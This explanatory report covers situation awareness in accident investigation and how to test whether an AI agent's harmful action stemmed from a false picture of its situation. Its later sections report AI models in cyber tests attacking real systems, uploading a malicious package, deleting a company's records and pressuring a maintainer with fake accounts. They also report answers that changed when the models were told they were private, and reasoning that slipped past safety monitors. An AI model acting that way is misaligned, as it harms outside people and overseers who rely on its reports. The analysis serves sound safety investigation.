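None of the four systems clearly deals with facts that change while the agent isn't observing them. Agent-BRACE's instructions reserve "confirmed" for what the agent has just observed, and assign "almost certain" to anything it observed earlier and has not seen contradicted. At step 60, the database agent would therefore record the lock as almost certainly free. PoS looks for contradictions with the evidence so far, and an old reading of the lock doesn't contradict any of that evidence. When ReBel can't verify a belief at once, it waits for later evidence and then rewards or penalises the original statement. It could therefore penalise the agent for correctly stating at step 10 that the lock was free, if the agent found it held at step 60.

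The benchmarks don't expose these weaknesses because all four systems were tested in the same simulated household, where things change only when the agent changes them. Ding and colleagues count looking again at something already known as a redundant action. That is fair there, but the same rule would penalise the database agent for checking the lock.

More accurate records do not always lead to better decisions either. When Singh and colleagues stopped rewarding their larger model for accurate claims and correct updates, average success fell from 79% to 75%, but success on cooking tasks rose from 69% to 82%. Maintaining a record can also use many tokens. On a benchmark of software failures, PoS raised one model's accuracy from 24% with the plain transcript to 39%. But it used about 1.8 million tokens per task, five times as many as the transcript, while the database agent would need only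 a few hundred to read the lock again.

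## How accidents with people and automated vehicles are traced to a lost picture

Accident investigators have to work out after the harm what a pilot, a doctor or a car's software took to be true, whereas researchers can stop a test and ask an agent what it believes. Investigators often conclude that someone had lost situation awareness. In Endsley's review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, as summarised by her company SA Technologies, problems with awareness were a major cause of 88% of the accidents that involved human error. The figure's value as an explanation depends on how a reviewer decides that awareness has failed.

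### Sorting errors by level

Endsley divides awareness errors into several types at each of her three levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applies her scheme to cases from a German system in which hospital staff anonymously report mistakes and near misses. The table gives examples from these cases.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
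|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information missing or forgotten | A doctor who took over a patient didn't know that the infusion lines were full of concentrated adrenaline |
| 1 | Information hard to detect | A doctor on emergency call didn't hear the pager in a noisy ward |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor, then found very low blood pressure |
| 1 | Misperception | Someone mistook a bag of starch solution for saline |
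| 2 | Wrong understanding of how something works | Someone gave drugs meant for the stomach into a vein |
| 2 | Too much reliance on the usual value | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual strength, 50 times what the patient needed |
| 3 | Failure to anticipate | An anaesthetist saw a scar from an old opening in the windpipe but didn't expect trouble inserting a breathing tube |

Two experts read each report, identified the critical action, and decided whether poor awareness had led to it and at which level. They found an awareness error in 163 of the 200 reports. If errors at several levels were connected, they recorded only the lowest. For example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and so nobody realised that the patient's oxygen was falling, they counted a perception error but no comprehension error. This rule makes level 1 errors look more common and the others rarer.

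Debra Jones and Endsley had used the same scheme in 1996 on 143 incidents from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers report voluntarily. They placed 76% of the errors at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 3% at level 3. In the hospital reports the shares were 47%, 39% and 15%. (Schulz and colleagues give lower figures, because they divide by all 200 reports and not by the 163 with an awareness error.)

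Schulz and colleagues suggest that hospitals have more errors of comprehension because their staffing and training are less standardised than an airline's. Pilots also have a fixed set of instruments, while an anaesthetist has to decide what to measure. But some of the difference may come from how the two experts coded the cases. In 90% of cases they initially agreed on whether there was an awareness error, but they agreed on its level in only 67%, compared with the roughly 36% agreement expected by chance. If a doctor misses a fall in blood pressure because nobody inserted a line to measure it, one coder could call this missing information (level 1) and another could call it a failure to understand that the patient needed the line (level 2).

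The small share at level 3 doesn't show that people are good at projection. Someone who misreads an instrument will usually also mispredict what happens next, but a lowest-level rule counts only the misreading. People writing a report afterwards are also more likely to mention a missed alarm than a forecast nobody made.

### What the reports leave out

*Human Factors Analysis of Helicopter Air Ambulance Accidents, Incidents, and Events* (Baumgartner, Durham and colleagues, 2024) compared the human factors coded in 102 voluntary reports and 53 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident reports about US air ambulances. Poor situation awareness was the most common factor in both, appearing in 58% of the voluntary reports and 49% of the accident reports. Errors of judgement were more common in the accident reports (42%) than in the voluntary reports (17%).

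Bad judgement may be more likely to end in a crash. People may also find it easier to report that they failed to notice something than that they made a poor choice, in which case voluntary reports exaggerate the role of awareness. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that reporters choose what to include, may not know everything that happened, and cannot be questioned later because they are anonymous. Investigators writing official accident reports have little direct evidence of what the crew understood if the crew died.

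Hospital reports have similar gaps. Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that staff are less likely to report severe complications that could lead to a lawsuit, and the people who run the system sometimes delete details to protect anonymity.

None of these studies coded uneventful flights or operations for comparison. Suppose pilots miss something important before 88% of accidents. If they also do so on 80% of flights that end well, missing something multiplies the risk of an accident by only about 1.8. If they do so on 20% of those flights, it multiplies the risk by about 29. The share of accidents with an awareness error is the same in both cases, so we can't work out from that share alone how dangerous such errors are.

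### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a final report published in 2012.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, after ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The left display wrongly showed the speed falling from about 275 knots to 60. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost real speed as it climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept the nose up.

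From 2:10:51, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the co-pilot at the controls may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression "we have speed", cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The noise of the air, the shaking of the aircraft and an arrow on his display indicating acceleration could all have supported this belief. Yet he had earlier set the engines to full thrust, which fits a response to a stall. The investigators conclude that he mixed responses to two opposite problems, stall and overspeed.

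Either the stall warning or the airspeed could have shown him his mistake. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all three speed displays again showed the same speed, 185 knots, which was 90 knots below the reading before the autopilot disconnected. The displays remained valid for about half a minute.

Other cues were misleading or missing. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, so the cockpit was already noisy. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. Once the stall was deep enough, the speed readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose for a short time, the readings recovered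 and the warning came back.

His colleague had part of the correct picture. He saw that they were climbing and told the other pilot several times to descend. But he then went back to looking for the fault and switched the source of the other pilot's speed readings just as the original was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

The accident is hard to assign to one level. The BEA can't rule out that the noise kept the crew from recognising the stall warning, which would be a failure at level 1. If they heard it and dismissed it, they failed at level 2. The investigators also say that the pilots didn't anticipate how quickly the climb would use up their speed, which is a failure at level 3. The level matters because each failure needs a different remedy. A quieter cockpit would help a crew that can't pick out the warning, but not one that hears it and thinks it is false.

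### Taking over from automation

The Air France co-pilots had to take control within seconds of the autopilot's failure. People supervising an automated system often do badly when they suddenly have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task. Some participants made decisions without help, some had advice from an expert system, and at the other extreme the system made the decisions itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

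People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They knew the basic facts (level 1) about as well, but scored lower on questions about what the situation meant (level 2). Being more involved in the decisions reduced this loss of comprehension. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was passive processing, in which participants looked at the information but did not need to do anything with it.

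The experiment shows that automation affected both comprehension and recovery. It doesn't fully establish that poor comprehension caused the slow recovery, because people who watch a system decide also get less practice at deciding. Level 2 questions are still the right ones to ask a supervisor, because someone who has watched the database agent for two hours may know which copy is live but not whether it is safe to stop the migration halfway.

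Air France 447 is only partly an example of this problem. The pilots lost the autopilot and their airspeed readings at the same time, near the upper limit of the aircraft's flight envelope, so we can't tell how well they would have done if they had been flying by hand all along.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

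The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the investigation. The software classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's findings that the system tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

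The two failures were connected because the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go whenever the classification changed. A person who has moved 1.4 metres towards a lane in the past second and is now 4 metres from it will reach it in about three seconds at that speed. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road, even though it had her current position at each moment.

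This looks like a failure of projection, since the car needed to predict where she would be. But Endsley's scheme lists memory loss under level 1, so a coder who always chose the lowest applicable level would record a failure of perception. That would describe the system poorly, because its sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. The software also had a gap at level 2 because, according to the NTSB, its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An agent can lose evidence in a similar way when a compaction keeps the latest status of a copy job but drops the earlier readings that showed how fast the job was progressing.

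The human operator failed at level 1 because she was looking down at the console, where she had put her phone. Endsley and Kiris's experiment doesn't explain her lapse, because their participants kept up with the basic facts but lost track of what they meant. Hers was a failure of attention, which is another way that automation can take a supervisor out of the loop.

By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was designed to handle. The designers had chosen that limit, so even identifying her perfectly at that point would not have been enough.

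### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Clearing the lane makes sense after a minor side impact. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still visible in one of the car's cameras.

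The car's picture was wrong at level 1, because it didn't include a person under the car, and at level 2, because it misjudged what kind of crash had happened. The second error explains why the car moved, but its decision rule was also at fault. A human driver who has just hit someone and can't see where they are should keep the car still and get out to look, because moving could do enormous harm and waiting only blocks a lane. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after a similar crash, which protects a pedestrian even when the software hasn't located her.

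### The objection about hindsight

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that "loss of situation awareness" explains very little. An investigator knows how the flight ended and which facts turned out to matter, compares those facts with what the crew seemed to know, and calls the difference a loss of awareness. Every crew that crashes unexpectedly will have such a gap, so using the term only restates that they were surprised, which is the circularity Billings warned about. Dekker and Hollnagel compare it to a folk model, which replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it into parts that someone could measure and possibly prove wrong.

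In one of the air ambulance cases, the NTSB's probable cause for a night accident was that the pilot didn't identify a power line on the first approach and then failed to avoid it. Baumgartner and colleagues cite this as a lapse in situation awareness, but we already knew that the pilot hadn't seen the line, and the label doesn't explain why.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is distinct and measurable. It differs from performance, because an operator with good awareness can still perform badly and one with poor awareness can perform well. They also argued that it is useful for diagnosis, since an operator who misunderstands the situation needs different help from one who is overloaded or trusts the automation too much.

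The National Academies cite 47 studies, from Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many other studies found no link, but if "loss of awareness" were only another name for failure, measuring awareness could not predict performance in advance.

This reply is a better defense of the concept than of most accident reports. The experiments measured awareness before the outcome was known, whereas an investigator usually has to infer the crew's beliefs from their actions. Dekker and Hollnagel are right about reports that infer lost awareness from the crash, but they are less convincing about a case like Air France 447, where a recorder preserved the pilots' words and control movements second by second.

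Hindsight also affects what investigators think the operator should have known. Schulz and colleagues write that to judge a person fairly, investigators have to consider the working conditions and what the person knew at the time, as well as the information available. Comparing several operators helps. In Garland and Endsley, Billings suggests that if expert operators consistently know less than they could, the cause is how the system presents information or how they were trained. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had often doubted the stall warning too, so the Air France crew's silence about it probably wasn't just a personal lapse.

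### What an investigator has to show

To attribute an accident to a false picture, an investigator needs evidence of the operator's belief that is independent of the accident. The investigator must also show that a cue to the truth was available in time, that the action made sense given the false belief, and that a correct belief would probably have led to a different action early enough to help. The three cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

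| | Air France 447 | Uber's software | Cruise's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the belief | The pilot's remark about speed, and his use of idle thrust and speedbrakes | Recorded classifications and predicted paths | Recorded classification of the crash as a side impact |
| Cue to the truth | Stall warning, and three matching speed readings | The pedestrian's earlier positions | A camera view of her legs |
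| Action fits the belief | Partly; full thrust fits a stall better | Yes, since the car predicted no collision until the end | Yes, since the car was clearing the lane |
| Correct belief would have helped | Yes when the warning began, but probably not a minute later | Probably, if it had come a few seconds earlier | Probably, since the car had already stopped |

The second and fourth rows depend on timing. When the stall warning began, lowering the nose would have brought the aircraft back within its limits. According to the BEA, by about 2:12 only a very purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. Showing that the captain misread the situation after he returned at 2:11:42 therefore explains much less of the accident than showing what the co-pilot believed a minute earlier.

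An explanation is also more useful if it includes why the belief was wrong. In another air ambulance accident, the pilot had dimmed a warning panel at dusk and so couldn't see the caution lights showing that the fuel pumps were off and the supply tanks were low. This is a level 1 failure, like the missed power line, but here the investigators identified what kept the information from the pilot. Their finding suggests a specific remedy, such as keeping fuel warnings visible even when the panel is dimmed.

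With software, investigators can test the last condition by running the recorded sensor data through a changed version. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that a better picture would have prevented the collision or made it less severe. But Uber had made extensive changes to the software, so the result doesn't show how much the discarded history contributed. In a cleaner test, investigators would change only the rule that discarded the history and check whether the old software then brakes.

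## Deciding whether an agent's harmful action came from a false picture

If the harness saved the run, an investigator can test whether a false picture led to an agent's harmful action. The investigator restores the agent at an earlier step, corrects the fact it had wrong, and lets it continue. If the agent no longer takes the harmful action, the false picture contributed to it. If it still does, the cause is more likely to be its goals, permissions or judgement.

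### Finding where the picture went wrong

Suppose the database agent deletes the old server's copy at step 230 because it believes that copy is retired. But a colleague had moved customers back to the old server at step 165, so the company loses every order placed since then. For each important step, the investigator reconstructs what was true, what the agent had seen, what its context still contained and what it wrote.

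| Step | What was true | What the agent had seen | What its context contained | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | New copy live | Its own switch succeeded | The same | "Old copy retired." |
| 165 | Old copy live again | Nothing about the change | Nothing about the change | Nothing about it |
| 171 | Old copy live | The colleague's chat message about moving customers back | The message | "Customers are back on the old server." |
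| 200 | Old copy live | The message, at step 171 | A new summary: "Customers moved to new server, old copy retired." | The summary |
| 230 | Old copy live | The message, at step 171 | The summary | "Old copy is retired. Deleting it to free space." |

If what the agent had seen didn't match the truth, it needed another check or better tools. If the agent had seen a fact that its context no longer contained, compaction removed the fact. If the context contained the fact but the agent wrote something else, the model misread, overlooked or misreported it. If the agent stated the right picture but acted against it, it made a bad decision.

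The table shows two gaps. Between steps 165 and 171 the agent had not heard about the switch back, but the colleague's message closed that gap before it did any harm. The second gap opened at step 200 and lasted until the deletion, so the replay should start at step 200. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to failed agent runs. It looks for the error whose consequences best explain the outcome, which may not be the first error because capable agents often repair their early mistakes.

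Language models are still poor at this kind of diagnosis. GPT-5.1 alone attributed failures correctly only 18% of the time. Bi and colleagues' system, which turns the run into a structured record and tests for each type of failure separately, located the failing step in at most 78% of runs by automatically generated agent systems and 34% of runs by hand-built ones. A person should therefore check the step before anyone builds a replay on it. Reviewers can also limit the hindsight bias common in accident reports by first filling in what the agent had seen and then judging what it did.

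### Replaying the run with the fact corrected

The investigator restores the database agent to its state just after the compaction at step 200, replaces the real company with a simulated one, and runs three groups of 40 forks. The first group keeps the original summary. In the second, the investigator rewrites an irrelevant line, such as the database's version number. In the third, the investigator changes the line about the old copy to "old copy live again since step 165". Suppose 34 forks delete the old copy in the first group, 33 in the second, and two in the third. Correcting one fact then cuts the deletion rate from 85% to 5%, while the irrelevant edit barely changes it. Unlike the earlier two-by-two table, this comparison shows that the false belief led to the wrong action.

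The investigator should replace the false line, because if the summary contains both versions, the agent has to choose between them. The new line should state a fact and give no instruction. "Do not delete the old copy" would probably prevent the harm whatever the agent believed, so the result would not be evidence about the agent's picture. A freeze question in a separate fork can then show whether the correction worked. If the agent still answers that the old copy is retired, the replay has not yet tested a correct picture.

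Suppose instead that the agent deletes the copy in 31 of the 40 corrected forks, and its reasoning mentions that the copy is live. The investigator can then change other things one at a time. If the deletions stop when the user no longer demands free disk space by noon, the agent was putting that goal ahead of the orders. If they stop when the instructions state that only the colleague may approve a deletion, the agent was wrong about what it was allowed to do. If none of these changes stops the deletions, the most likely fault is the agent's judgement. Removing its access to the delete command would also prevent the harm, but wouldn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

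### The records an investigation needs

Many companies do not keep the records that this procedure needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for finding the causes of incidents and list the information it requires. It has three groups of causes:

- System factors are the same in every use of the agent, such as its training, the developer's standing instructions and the harness code.
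- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They come last in the causal chain, and the other two groups help to produce them.

Observation and understanding correspond roughly to Endsley's levels 1 and 2, but the framework has no separate category for projection. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" refers to a flaw in the agent's observable behavior and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

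In the database case, the harness's summarising instructions are a system factor, and the colleague's decision to announce the switch only in the team's chat is a contextual factor. The agent's own error was to draw a conclusion from incomplete information, which is a failure of understanding under the framework. All three descriptions are true, and each suggests a different repair. A replay can test the explanations that the framework produces.

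The table matches the framework's list of records to the procedure.

| To rebuild | The investigator needs |
|---|---|
| What was true | The state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it |
| What the agent had seen | Every message, web page and tool output, with times |
| What its context contained | The complete input to every call of the model, and logs from the harness |
| What it stated | Its reasoning, replies and requests to use tools |
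| The run itself, for a replay | The exact model version, its settings, the harness code and access to the model |

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the less sensitive items, with private details removed, and want developers to keep the rest for investigators. But in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the database company found the missing orders in a quarterly audit, the evidence could already be gone. Outsiders also can't read encrypted summaries like those in Codex.

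Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how missing records can hinder an investigation. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, which would be a false picture, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. There isn't enough public information to tell which happened, and they say investigators would need the model's reasoning and detailed logs to find out.

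### Three models that attacked real systems

The most complete first-hand investigations so far cover cybersecurity tests that accidentally reached the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of them and analyses three in depth. Each Claude model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

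Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

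In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. By then it had replayed the runs with edited evidence, and the results differed between the models.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | Change in the replay | Result |
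|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Hints that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | It stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% of unedited ones |
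| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |

Opus 4.7 had an accurate picture of what its target was but not of what it was allowed to attack. Telling it what the target was would have achieved nothing, so an investigator who tests only the most obvious possible false belief could wrongly conclude that the agent's picture didn't matter.

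The result for the internal model is the clearest because Anthropic also inserted a neutral sentence into its reasoning, and the model then stopped in only 14% of replays. But the false picture was not the only cause. In the real run, the model had no way to abandon a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic gave it a command for doing so, it used the command every time within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. The model did eventually recognise a real company and stop in the original run, but it stopped in so few of the unedited replays that this may have been luck.

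The hints given to Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to the upload, they raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued about as often as before. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of answers acknowledged that they might after the hints, compared with 10% without them, a difference that chance could explain. The hints changed what the model mentioned much more than what it concluded. They therefore didn't fully correct its picture, and the fact that it continued doesn't show that it knowingly ignored the danger. The single unambiguous line came closer to correcting its picture, and it stopped the original attack.

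### When telling the agent the truth did not help

A different Mythos 5 incident at UK AISI was more troubling. In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing the model's hacking ability, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. In August, UK AISI still could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

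Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a procedure close to the one above. They compacted the transcript just before the model would have submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 statements to the summary. These statements suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the run continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

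After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. This suggests that the attacks depended less on whether the model had been told that the maintainer was real than on whether it had been told not to attack. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

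These results are strong evidence that supplying the facts does not always prevent an attack, but weaker evidence that the model had a correct picture when it attacked. The older claims that the maintainer was simulated could remain in the summary beside the new statements, and in at least one run the model reasoned about the contradiction. In some runs the model continued to describe the maintainer as simulated. The models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so in many runs the question may not have come up. As with the fast system JEV, a correct answer in a fork doesn't show that the model used that answer when it acted.

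The point where a replay starts can also affect its result. Mythos 5 had already planned the attack when Järviniemi and colleagues restored it, and a model tends to continue what it has been doing. Anthropic measured this tendency in the PyPI incident by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed. If a replay of the database agent began at step 229, the agent would already have prepared the deletion, so the replay could understate how much a false picture mattered.

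Another difficulty with these replays is that the target really is simulated, so a model that says so is right and the edited summary is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. AI safety researchers count this recognition as part of situational awareness, and it can invalidate a test of situation awareness in Endsley's sense.

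### Mistakes and lies

After the deletion, the database agent might report to the user, "The old copy was retired, so I removed it. No orders were affected." Both sentences are false, but they aren't lies if the agent believed them, and its summary supported them. If the agent then reads an alert about missing orders, and a fork answers "the orders since step 165 are gone", but the original run still sends the user the same report, that report is probably dishonest. The wording is the same in both cases, so judging honesty requires measuring the agent's picture independently of the report. The same applies to omissions. Failing to mention a failed backup test misleads the user whether or not the agent knew about the failure, but it is concealment only if the agent knew.

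Anthropic tried several ways to compare what Mythos 5 wrote with what it might have known. In one, it showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the PyPI incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described only 1% of them that way. This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but not that it did so during the run. The separate instances also had not been told that there was no internet access.

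An agent that trusts its instructions should discount some contrary evidence, but only up to a point. Suppose it starts 99% sure that its environment is simulated, and that each sign of reality is twice as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. After seven independent signs, the probability that the environment is real is $128/(128+99)$, or about 56%. The signs in the incident were not fully independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce many of them. Even so, a statement that the internet was simulated could be an honest mistake early on but is much harder to defend more than a thousand actions later.

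Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The share of replies that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read. If an agent's answer depends on who will read it, at least some of its answers don't simply report what it believes about the situation. But nearly three quarters of the private replies still denied any harm, so this result doesn't show that the model usually knew its actions might be harmful. Describing the reply as private might also have led the model to think there was something to admit.

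When the model conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. Anthropic argues that at least one of the two answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the answers could be unreliable without being dishonest if the model had no settled belief and composed each one when asked, as models do when they claim to have chosen a secret number and then change it.

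Mythos 5's activations provided only weak evidence that it knew the environment was real when it called it simulated. Anthropic's method for translating activations into text produced text suggesting the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

Another possibility besides a mistake or a lie, and one that fits Mythos 5 well, is that the model held a false picture because that picture allowed it to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also have these files, so the file should not have changed the model's estimate. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument,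 and every one they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

This one-sidedness suggests motivated reasoning, but a test in which the maintainer really was simulated would be more convincing. Here the maintainer was real, so there was plenty of good evidence for that conclusion and less need for bad arguments to support it. Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which is better evidence of motivated reasoning because it makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

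A replay cannot show whether an agent sincerely believed its target was simulated or used that belief as an excuse, because the agent would stop in either case once it learned the target was real. The agent's next actions may help distinguish the two. In one set of replays, Anthropic showed the internal research model only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. The model never attacked them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that was merely confused would have had less reason to start another search.

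### Errors in both directions

An investigator can excuse misconduct as confusion or mistake a lapse for misconduct. Anthropic later said that its July explanation had made the first error. Automated monitors can also make this error. Anthropic ran its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the three main incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because they concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

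An investigator who suspects bad intent can easily make the opposite error and read ambiguous evidence as a confession. Some of the text that Anthropic decoded from the model's activations described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the phrase may only describe what the model was writing, an argument that its situation was simulated, and that the model would probably have continued anyway.

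Either error can leave the cause of the deletion unfixed. If the company wrongly decides that the database agent deleted the copy on purpose, it may replace the model and keep the harness, and the next model will lose the colleague's message in the same way. If it wrongly blames the summary for a deletion the agent would have made anyway, better summaries will not protect the next live copy. During the investigation, the company can require a person to approve every deletion, which reduces the danger under either explanation.

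### When a better picture makes an agent more dangerous

Correcting an agent's false picture helps only if the agent would act well on the accurate one. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not try, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. A more accurate picture of how to get past the obstacle would probably have led to more attempts. The researchers think this may partly explain why attempts became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

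Newer Claude models attacked in at most 1% of runs. When they didn't attack, they mostly said that doing so would be harmful or out of scope. They were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. Their lower attack rate may therefore reflect better goals or a better picture of when they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much is due to each.

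Suppose the replays show that the database agent deletes the old copy even when it knows the copy is live, because it puts free disk space above everything else. Telling it more about the maintenance lock could then help it find a moment when the colleague isn't in the way. The company should take away its permission to delete before trying to improve its picture.
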